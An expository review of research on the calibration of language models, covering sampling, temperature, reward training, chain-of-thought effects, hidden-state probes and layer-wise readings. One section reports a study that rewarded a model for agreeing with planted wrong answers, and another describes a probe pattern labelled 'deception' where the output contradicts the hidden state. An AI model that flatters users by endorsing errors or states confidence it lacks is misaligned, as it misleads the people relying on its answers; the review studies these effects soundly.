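Sampling lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the answers stay calibrated if the program reports each one with its overall probability. The sampled As come with 70% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and both figures are 30% for the sampled Bs. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 58%. Calibration fails only if the program attaches the wrong probability to an answer, for instance by reporting 70% for whichever letter it draws.

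Temperature is a setting that does change the probabilities. The program divides the model's scores by a number T before applying softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probability of A becomes

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

At T = 0.5 the model gives A in 84.5% of runs, although A is still right on only 70% of the questions. Judged by answer frequency, it looks overconfident by 14.5 points. At T = 2 it gives A in about 60% of runs and looks underconfident. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 58% to 64%, but the frequency of an answer then no longer shows how likely it is to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at T = 1, so this effect does not influence their results.

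### Why rewards push probabilities towards certainty

Reinforcement learning scores complete answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model answers A with probability q. Its average reward in the example is

0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward rises with q, the probability of answering A, until q = 1. The calibrated model, with q = 0.70, gets an expected reward of 0.58, while a model that always answers A gets 0.70. Training that rewards only correctness therefore removes the 30% probability of B, even though B is right 30% of the time. Confidence in A rises to 100%, while its accuracy stays at 70%.

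Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this limits the change. A common form subtracts β × KL from the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best compromise multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. A has an average reward of 0.7 and B of 0.3, so with β = 0.2 the two weights are

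A: 0.70 × e^3.5 ≈ 23.18  B: 0.30 × e^1.5 ≈ 1.34

The probability of A is then 23.18 / 24.52, or about 0.945. With a stronger penalty of β = 1 it would be 0.78, and with β = 0.05 it would exceed 0.999. In each case the probability depends on the penalty as well as the evidence, so it is no longer a forecast of how often A is right.

Reward training of this kind has much the same effect as a low temperature, so a high temperature could counteract it. In the example, dividing the scores by 3.36 brings 0.945 back to 0.70. The right divisor depends on the question, so a single temperature corrects most of the distortion here but not all of it. On questions where A is right 90% of the time, the same training would raise the probability to 0.998, and a temperature of 3.36 would lower it to 0.86 instead of 0.90. Where A is right 60% of the time, the same temperature would give 0.603, close to the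 correct 0.60. If training had pushed a probability all the way to 1, no temperature could restore the original value.

### Multiple-choice results before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues reported this pattern in 2022. They tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on MMLU, the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, and several other datasets. With lettered options, ECE fell as the models grew larger and when the prompt contained solved examples. Nakkiran and colleagues later found no such benefit from size, but they measured answer frequency on open questions, not letter probabilities.

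Kadavath and colleagues also found that replacing the last option with "none of the above" made base models much less accurate and much worse calibrated. Even the largest model gave the new option too little probability. A base model that is well calibrated when comparing concrete answers can therefore be poorly calibrated when it has to judge whether all of them are wrong.

They then tested versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects human preferences between replies. These versions were badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on all three tests they tried. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature can correct.

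The best-known illustration of post-training worsening calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, based on a subset of MMLU. The pre-trained model's confidence nearly matched its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. The charts compare the model only before and after post-training, so they do not show which stage of post-training made calibration worse.

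In the same year, He et al. looked at the separate stages. They first compared Llama base models with post-trained versions on seven multiple-choice tasks. Every post-trained model had a higher average ECE across the tasks than its base model. Solved examples in the prompt improved the base models' calibration but made little difference to the post-trained ones.

They then followed two models through post-training. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies with the same next-token loss as before, and then through training on preferences:

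- For a version of Mistral 7B, confidence on MMLU stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones.
- For a version of Llama 7B, confidence rose in both stages, the second of which used reinforcement learning.

The Mistral result fits the theory well, because the model stayed calibrated as long as the loss was cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same contrast on open-ended questions, but they used closely related versions of Mistral 7B, so their result is not independent confirmation. The Llama result fits less well, because confidence also rose during the stage that used cross-entropy.

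A controlled experiment by He and colleagues suggests why fine-tuning can make a model overconfident. They trained Llama 7B on a very simple task, picking the option that contained a given word. Calibration on MMLU stayed close to the base model's level when training affected only the format of the reply, but the model became overconfident when training affected its choice of letter. The overconfidence was most severe with DPO but also appeared with supervised fine-tuning.

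Training with cross-entropy therefore does not ensure calibration on questions unlike those in training. On the simple task, the fine-tuned model picked the right word every time, so a probability near 1 was justified. The model continued to give one letter nearly all the probability on MMLU, where it was wrong much more often, which shows that fine-tuning can cause overconfidence even without human preferences.

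He and colleagues also tested how well one temperature corrects a larger model, the post-trained Llama 2 70B. The values they fitted ranged from 1.25 for a science quiz to 3.62 for judging whether online comments were toxic. They obtained these values by matching the probabilities of the base model on five examples per task. The results for four MMLU subjects show why a single setting is risky:

| MMLU subject | ECE before correction | ECE at temperature 2.5 | ECE with fitted temperature |
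|---|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 0.373 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| Professional law | 0.313 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| Marketing | 0.065 | 0.178 | 0.038 |
| High school government and politics | 0.051 | 0.146 | 0.066 |

A temperature of 2.5 greatly improved calibration in law, where the model had been very overconfident, but made the model underconfident in marketing and government, where it had been well calibrated. Most subjects have too few questions for small differences to be meaningful, but these changes are larger than noise would normally produce.

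All these models are now several generations old. Kong and colleagues compared newer base and post-trained models, and their results are consistent with the earlier findings. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards, because the post-trained models wrote out their reasoning before giving a letter and the base models did not.

### A reward for agreeing with wrong answers

A reward need not favour correct answers. Models trained on human approval can become sycophantic, agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to be sycophantic also damages its calibration.

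He trained Qwen3 8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for hedging. Words that expressed certainty could add as much as 0.5. As a control, he used supervised fine-tuning to train a second copy of the model on 3,000 correct trivia answers.

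| Model | ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for sycophancy | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The ECE rose by only 0.006, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse named in the paper's title. Sahoo acknowledges that the result is not significant but treats the increase as a sign of what longer training might do. Sampling noise could easily produce a difference of this size, so replication would be needed to establish that effect.

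His recalibration results don't show lasting damage either. He fitted a correction to each model on 200 questions and tested it on the other 800. The sycophantic model's ECE fell to 0.042, slightly above the control's 0.037. He interprets the difference as a trace of the reward, but the model without any fine-tuning ended higher than both, at 0.060.

The experiment is also a poor test of what rewards do to a base model. Sahoo calls Qwen3 8B the base model, but Nakkiran and colleagues list it among the post-trained ones, and the version with only next-token training has a different name. Qwen3 8B's earlier post-training could already have raised its confidence. The model also resisted the new training at first, correcting the planted error in two of three sample prompts. The experiment does show that 750 steps of this reward had little measurable effect on the letter probabilities of one post-trained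 model.

### How a chain of thought changes the probability

Reasoning can distort confidence without any further training. Suppose that, for the same 1,000 questions, 70% of the model's chains of thought end in A and 30% in B, regardless of which letter is right. After a chain that ends with "so the answer must be A", the model may give A a probability of 0.99, and it may do the same for B after a chain that ends in B.

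A single sampled answer is right 58% of the time, just as when the program sampled a letter directly, but its letter probability is now 99%, which is 41 points too high. That 99% may be an excellent forecast of the next token, because a text that has just argued for A nearly always goes on to name A. But it is a poor forecast of whether A is right, because it is conditional on that argument and leaves out the chance that another chain of reasoning would have argued for B.

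The overall probability can still be estimated from repeated runs. A appears in 70% of chains and is right 70% of the time, so the answer frequency is still calibrated. The example assumes that reasoning does not help the model tell the questions apart. If reasoning raised the accuracy of a single chain to 95%, a letter probability of 0.99 would be only four percentage points too high.

When reasoning does help, answer frequency can instead be underconfident. Suppose that 60% of chains reach the right result on every problem in a maths test, while the wrong ones scatter over many different results. The most common answer is then right almost every time, but its frequency is only 60%, about 40 points too low. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the underconfidence of base models on GSM8K in this way. The most common answer was nearly always right, but often won by a small margin. The same model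 can look overconfident if confidence is read from the probability of the letter or number at the end of a single chain. That probability may be 0.99 when the answer is right 60% of the time, which is 39 points too high.

### Multiple-choice answers with and without reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how reasoning before answering affects letter probabilities. They gave seven models the MMLU questions twice, once asking for only a letter and once asking the model to think through at least three steps first. Both times, they used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence.

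Accuracy and average confidence both rose in all seven models when they reasoned. Better answers can't explain the whole rise in confidence, because confidence increased more on wrong answers than on right ones. Fu and colleagues also calculated ECE on only the questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is necessarily the same, so any change in ECE must come from the confidence values.

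| Model | All questions: direct | All questions: after reasoning | Same letter both times: direct | Same letter both times: after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
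| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With reasoning, ECE over all questions rose for five models and fell slightly for the two from OpenAI. It rose for all seven on questions where the model chose the same letter with and without reasoning. The overall ECE of the OpenAI models probably fell because reasoning corrected enough of their wrong answers to outweigh the extra confidence. The Brier score improved for the OpenAI models and Gemma, and got worse for the other four.

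Two of the replies they examined illustrate the mechanism. In one, a model had to say which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The right answer was bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. The model wrongly argued that all four were symptoms, then chose bradycardia anyway. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than when it gave the same answer without reasoning, even though its argument did not support that answer. In the other reply, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong letter with a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. After reasoning, the letter probability can therefore still be slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but it remains far too high when the answer is wrong.

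On questions whose answers did not change, ECE rose by 0.02 in Gemma and the two OpenAI models, but by 0.15 in the two Llama models. The seven models reasoned in response to a prompt, and none belongs to the later generation that developers trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The results do not measure the size of the effect in those later models, or how reasoning affects the confidence a model states in words.

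## Evidence that probes on hidden states are better calibrated

A model's hidden states may contain a sound estimate even when its output is distorted. The model calculates its output probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, so that state holds at least as much information as the probabilities. Middle layers may also hold information that later layers lose. If the hidden states do contain a sound estimate, a probe could recover it.

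How much it matters that a probe is better calibrated than a model's output depends on how confidence was measured from that output. Stated confidence is often far too high, so it is easy for a probe to be better calibrated. The same probe might still be worse calibrated than the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, especially after those probabilities are corrected using a few labelled answers.

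### Output probabilities and probes in two early models

Liu and colleagues compared probes with output probabilities in 2023. They used two base models, GPT2-XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and three datasets of two-way questions:

- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine.
- SciQ has science exam questions, for which they kept the right answer and one wrong one.
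- CREAK has true and false claims written by crowd workers.

The output reading compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. The probe was a logistic regression fitted to final hidden states on each dataset's training questions. It chose an answer itself, so its answers could differ from the model's.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of output probabilities | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy of weighted average |
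|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

They also drew calibration curves for GPT-J but did not calculate ECE. The probe's confidence was close to its accuracy on all three datasets. The output probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. On BoolQ, the probe was only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the output probabilities, so nearly all of its better calibration there must have come from its confidence values.

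These results seem to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated, but the two studies used different prompts. Nakkiran and colleagues put five solved examples in each prompt, while Liu and colleagues gave none and used a single prompt template per experiment. On CREAK, the output probabilities did no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues suggest that better prompts probably exist. Some of the probe's advantage on CREAK may therefore reflect a prompt that did not get the models to do the task.

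### What the disagreements look like

One of the paper's examples is the question "Is Sting a police officer?", to which the model wrongly gives "yes" a high probability. Suppose that probability is 90%. Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a probe can come out ahead:

- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure. It might give "no" 55%.
- **"Deception":** the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right. It might give "no" 95%. The authors take the word from earlier studies and do not claim that the models intend anything.
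- **Heterogeneity:** the output does better on some questions and the probe on others, and the probe's share is larger.

Only the second pattern suggests that the hidden state clearly encoded the right answer while the output contradicted it. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. In most disagreements at least one of the two was unsure, so Liu and colleagues credit much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. This supports the view that hidden states carry a better confidence estimate, but not the stronger claim that they hold many right answers missing from the generated text.

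The weighted averages in the table point the same way. Liu and colleagues combined the two readings as

p(answer) = λ × p_probe(answer) + (1 − λ) × p_output(answer)

and chose λ on 500 validation questions per dataset. On SciQ, the average raised GPT-J's accuracy by another 1.9 points over the probe. The output therefore contained useful information that the linear probe missed, even though the model computes both from the same final state.

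As a control, they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs and read its output probabilities again. The fine-tuned model was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ. So much of the probe's advantage in accuracy could have come from the labelled examples it was trained on. The control did not measure calibration, so it does not explain the probe's advantage in calibration.

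### A larger classifier on MMLU

In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2-7B on standard multiple-choice questions from MMLU and five other datasets. Their classifier, InternalInspector, is a neural network with many more parameters than a linear probe. It takes every layer's hidden state at the last input token, along with the attention and feed-forward outputs. One part of its training loss rewards correct predictions of whether the answer is right. The other, a contrastive loss, makes the internal states behind right answers more similar to each other and less similar to those behind wrong ones.

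| Source of confidence | ECE on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.243 |
| Output probability after temperature scaling | 0.154 |
| P(True), with three examples in the prompt | 0.412 |
| Linear classifier on last-layer states, found without labels | 0.245 |
| Classifier on last-layer states, trained on labels | 0.148 |
| InternalInspector without the contrastive loss | 0.111 |
| InternalInspector | 0.051 |

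InternalInspector had the lowest ECE on all six datasets. But on MMLU, temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, closed nearly half the ECE gap between the raw output probability and InternalInspector. After scaling, the output's ECE was only 0.006 higher than that of the trained classifier on the last layer. The classifier found without labels was no better than the raw output. On this evidence, a simple readout of the last layer has little advantage over recalibrated output probabilities on MMLU. InternalInspector's large improvement required a bigger network and data from every layer.

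A bigger network can also learn for itself which kinds of questions LLaMA-2 tends to get wrong, so its low ECE does not show that LLaMA-2 had already computed a calibrated estimate.

Beigi and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Write X for the question, Y for the model's answer, C for whether the answer is correct and Θ for the internal states. Their result is

I(C; Θ | X, Y) ≥ Δ − ε

The left side is the information that the internal states add about correctness when the question and the model's answer are already known. Δ is how much more information the internal states carry about the true answer than the output does, given the question. ε is the uncertainty about the true answer that remains once the question, the model's answer and its correctness are known. If Δ is large and ε is small, the internal states must add information about correctness.

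The assumption that Δ is large is false if taken literally. The model computes the hidden states at the end of the question from the question alone, with fixed weights, so they add no information once the exact question is known, and Δ cannot be positive. Hidden states may still hold information in a form that a small classifier can use, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### A probe between reasoning and answer

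The strongest evidence in favour of hidden states comes from Xi and colleagues, who tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their procedure for each model was as follows:

1. Give the model 10,000 TriviaQA training questions. For each one, it writes a chain of thought, a short answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. Have another model, Qwen3-32B, mark every answer right or wrong. In a human audit of 199 gradable answers, 198 of its marks were correct.
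3. Record the hidden state at the last token before the answer.
4. Fit a logistic regression at every layer, with various penalties on large weights.
5. Choose the layer and the penalty on separate TriviaQA questions.
6. Test the finished probe, without further changes, on 1,000 new questions from each of four datasets, with ten runs per question.

The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| Test | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
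|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The strongest evidence comes from EntityQuestions. The probe was trained on answers that were right about 73% of the time, but Qwen3-14B answered only 27% of its questions correctly. A probe that had learned only the average success rate in training would have reported 73% confidence on every question and had an ECE of about 0.47. Instead, the probe's confidence fell with the model's accuracy, and its ECE was 0.014.

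The probe's result on SimpleQA is less favourable than its ECE suggests. Its Brier score was 0.076, far better than the 0.532 of stated confidence, but a constant confidence of 6.6% would have done slightly better, at about 0.062. Choosing that constant requires the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, which the probe did not have in advance. Still, the probe added little information about which of these very hard questions the model would get right.

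The results for Ministral were similar. ECE fell from 0.247 to 0.023 on TriviaQA, from 0.627 to 0.043 on EntityQuestions and from 0.513 to 0.106 on NQ-open. On SimpleQA, an earlier version of the probe, taken one layer higher, had an ECE of 0.159, compared with 0.761 for stated confidence.

The selected layers were layer 24 of 40 for Qwen and layer 20 of 34 for Ministral, about 60% of the way through each model. The probe's input was the hidden state for Qwen and the feed-forward network's addition to the hidden state for Ministral. Results were about equally good from layer 21 to layer 27 for Qwen and from layer 20 to layer 24 for Ministral. Probes on layers closer to the output transferred less well to the other datasets.

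A good result could be luck when there are so many layers and penalties to choose from. To check this, Xi and colleagues found the worst ECE on each new dataset among the 40 configurations per model whose TriviaQA validation results were barely distinguishable from the best. For Qwen, the worst ECE was 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA, all still far below the ECE of stated confidence. A lucky choice of configuration therefore explains part of the very low 0.014 on EntityQuestions, but not the advantage over stated confidence.

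### Giving the text the same labels

Raw stated confidence uses no labels, so Xi and colleagues also recalibrated it on the 10,000 TriviaQA questions they had used for the probe. They used isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from stated confidence to accuracy. They also trained a logistic regression on features that require no hidden states: the length of the chain of thought, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities. Another baseline was the average probability of the answer's tokens after the chain of thought.

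| Test, Qwen3-14B | Stated, recalibrated | Text features | Answer-token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.251 | 0.014 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.689 | 0.022 |
| NQ-open | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.500 | 0.074 |
| SimpleQA | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.897 | 0.089 |

The values are ECEs. The probe's differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from a second set of sampled answers.

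On TriviaQA, recalibrating stated confidence with labels made it as well calibrated as the probe. On the other three datasets, the probe's ECE was three to twelve times lower. The recalibration was fitted to how often answers with a given stated confidence, say 95%, were right on TriviaQA, and that rate was different on harder questions. The probe was trained on the same labels but transferred much better. Access to labels cannot by itself explain this difference, so it is the best support for the view that the hidden state contains a confidence estimate that the text lacks. However, all four datasets ask short factual questions, and the probe's probabilities did not stay calibrated on mathematics problems.

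Some of the probe's advantage over answer frequency comes from how answers were counted. On TriviaQA, the two methods gave similar values for 58% of questions, and both were close to calibrated there. For another 13%, the probe gave much higher values. Accuracy on those questions was 77%, but answer frequency averaged only about 38%. It could not have been that low if all the right answers to a question had counted as the same answer, so the counting method must have split right answers with different wordings into separate groups.

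### The same comparison on multiple-choice questions

The gap was smaller when Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 40 knowledge subjects from MMLU. They trained a new probe on MMLU questions and asked each of 1,502 test questions with the options in four different orders. For Qwen3-14B, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.085 and the probe had an ECE of 0.030. For Ministral, the figures were 0.117 and 0.032.

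The gap is smaller partly because Qwen answered about 84% of the MMLU questions correctly. Its stated confidence was near 90% for almost every answer, which is a much smaller error when accuracy is 84% than when it is 7%. The probe still separated correct from incorrect answers better, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.73 for stated confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, the probe trained on MMLU had an ECE of 0.089, against 0.127 for stated confidence.

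These experiments did not compare the probe with option probabilities, so they show only that it beat stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. Such a comparison would also have to specify when to read the option probabilities, because a chain of thought inflates them, and probabilities read before it may be for a different answer than the one the model eventually gives.

### Forecasts of real events

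Sarfati and colleagues found a similar advantage on questions about future events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to make forecasts. It receives a question and retrieved news articles, reasons about them, and writes a short answer with a probability.

They compared probes at all 36 layers, at several positions in the chain of thought, and with three ways of combining hidden states from different tokens. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token ranked answers well but was overconfident. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21. It reduces each token's hidden state to two short lists of numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the products over the tokens. A linear classifier then turns these averages into a probability. The averaged products let the probe use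 information about which features tend to occur together, which a plain average of the hidden states would lose.

Over 3,020 forecasts, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true only 44% of the time. The forecasts come from ten runs on each of about 300 questions, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,020 separate questions would. The probe's advantage was smaller on two further sets of questions from other news sources. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports questions, against 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on Al Jazeera news questions, against 0.178.

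The probe and the stated confidence had almost the same AUROC on the main test, about 0.76, so the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Its advantage was that its probabilities were better scaled, and a simple recalibration of the stated confidence might have worked about as well on questions of this kind. The results on factual questions, where the probe also ranked answers better, are therefore stronger evidence that hidden states contain information missing from the text.

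The researchers repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. They trained each probe on 11,835 answers and tested it on 2,960.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probes also ranked the answers better here. But some chains of thought already contained the final answer or a probability, which a probe could pick up. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probes' AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055 and the interval included zero, so the better ranking is secure only for GLM-4.5-Air.

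These forecasting comparisons all tested probes against raw stated confidence. A test on competition mathematics was stricter because it also included recalibrated readings of the output. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, while the best alternative, recalibrated token probabilities, had 0.270. For a copy of the model trained both to solve problems and to state calibrated confidence, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), though the probe still had the higher AUROC (0.93 against 0.87). A probe's advantage in calibration can therefore disappear when training improves the model's stated confidence.

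### From French to other languages

Testing a probe in a new language is another way to check whether it has learned something general. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained probes only on French questions and tested them on English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. For one of their two datasets, Global-MMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU), they removed the answer options and kept the 4,215 questions that still made sense without them, so the experiment contains no option probabilities.

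Their probe averages the hidden states from all layers using learned weights and applies a linear classifier to the result. They tried it at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the answer. The output readings were stated confidence, P(True), and sequence likelihood, which is the probability of the answer's text adjusted for its length. The table gives the ECEs for Qwen3 8B, which answered without a chain of thought.

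| Language | Accuracy | Sequence likelihood | P(True) | Stated confidence | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26% | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Russian | 22% | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 22% | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Both versions of the probe beat stated confidence and sequence likelihood in all three languages. The probe applied at the end of the answer also beat P(True) in Spanish but did worse than it in Russian and Japanese.

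The comparison with P(True) means little, though. P(True)'s ECE nearly equals the model's accuracy in every language, as happens when a method gives almost every answer a confidence near zero. Its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54, which is about chance. Guo and colleagues found that P(True) can give tiny values for Qwen3 models when the program reads the probability of the word "True" at a point where the model is about to write something else. A similar fault may have occurred here.

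The probe was also poorly calibrated in absolute terms. A constant confidence of 27%, the model's accuracy in French, would have had an ECE of about 0.01 in Spanish and 0.05 in Russian and Japanese. A baseline that used only the training accuracy had an average Brier score of 0.19 across the languages, while the probe at the end of the answer scored 0.23 in Spanish, 0.39 in Russian and 0.31 in Japanese. Unlike a constant, the probe helped separate correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74, but stated confidence did so about as well, at 0.72 to 0.73.

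Kyriakou and colleagues report that calibration transfers best between languages in which the model is about equally accurate. That does not explain the Russian result, because accuracy in Russian was only five points lower than in French. With so few correct answers, an ECE of 0.42 must come mostly from overconfidence. A probe trained on Russian answers had an ECE of about 0.14 at the same position, so the hidden states contained a more usable signal, but the French probe did not put it on the right scale.

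## Reading multiple-choice answers from intermediate layers

The model's own output matrix can turn a hidden state into letter probabilities without the newly trained weights that a probe needs. The model normally applies this matrix only after the last layer. In a technique often called the logit lens, researchers apply it to an earlier hidden state to see which letter the model would favour if it stopped there.

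### How the probability of a letter changes with depth

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, write the calculation as

p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and W is the output matrix. It works at any depth because the hidden states of all layers have the same length.

The table shows invented scores for one question in a 32-layer model. The last column rescales the probabilities over the four letters.

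| Layer | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 28 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.997 |

Between layers 28 and 32, A's lead over B grows from 2.5 to 6, but A's probability has little room left to rise. Because of this saturation, another question with a lead of 9 would get a probability of 0.9999, almost the same as a question with a lead of 6. If the model is right on 70% of questions with this pattern, the probability at layer 24 is 4 percentage points too low and the one at the last layer is 30 points too high.

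A low probability at an early layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unsure. Training fitted the output matrix to last-layer states, so an early state may hold the answer in a form that the matrix can't decode.

An intermediate layer may also look well calibrated simply because average confidence rises through the layers. If it rises from about 25% in the early layers to nearly 100% at the end, it must pass the model's accuracy somewhere in between. The layer where this happens will tend to have a low ECE, just as some temperature would lower the ECE of the last layer. A better test is whether the earlier layer also has a higher AUROC than the last layer, since a single temperature hardly changes AUROC.

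### Why the last layer may be less calibrated

Zhou and colleagues suggest an explanation for models trained mostly on English. Earlier research found that intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, while later layers adapt it to the output language. Post-training acts most directly on the output, and for many models it is mainly in English. The last layer may therefore specialise in English in a way that harms its confidence estimates in other languages. This hypothesis fits their measurements, but they did not test it by changing the training.

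Reward training pushes probabilities towards certainty. A second hypothesis is that most of this change happens in the last layers, so reading answers from an earlier layer would avoid some of it. But training can change the weights of every layer, so intermediate states can't be assumed to match those of the model before post-training.

*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) found that, on MMLU, the upper layers of several open models correct the model's confidence after it has settled on an answer. A reading taken before this correction would miss its benefit. The paper also found that shifting the hidden states along a certain direction improves ECE without reducing accuracy.

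### The best layer depends on the language

Zhou and colleagues tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU that covers 15 languages including English. Each prompt contained eight solved examples. They kept the model's final answer and measured its probability at earlier layers, so accuracy stayed the same and only the confidence changed.

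In English, LLaMA3's calibration improved steadily with depth and was best at the last of its 32 layers, with an ECE of 0.046. In the other languages, the average ECE at the last layer was 0.231. Many of these languages had their lowest ECE at some point from layer 24 onwards, before calibration got worse again.

The researchers then compared three ways of using the earlier layers. The first uses the layer with the lowest average ECE. The second averages the probabilities from all layers that are better calibrated than the final layer. The third, LACE, also averages layers but chooses them separately for each language. The table gives the results for LLaMA3 and Aya, a multilingual model. "Recalibrated" means that isotonic regression has corrected the values.

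| Reading on MMMLU | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| Last layer, recalibrated | 0.202 | 0.63 | 0.092 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.71 | 0.176 | 0.67 |
| Average of better layers | 0.118 | 0.74 | 0.131 | 0.69 |
| Average of better layers, recalibrated | 0.096 | 0.73 | 0.077 | 0.68 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.68 |
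| LACE, recalibrated | 0.031 | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.67 |

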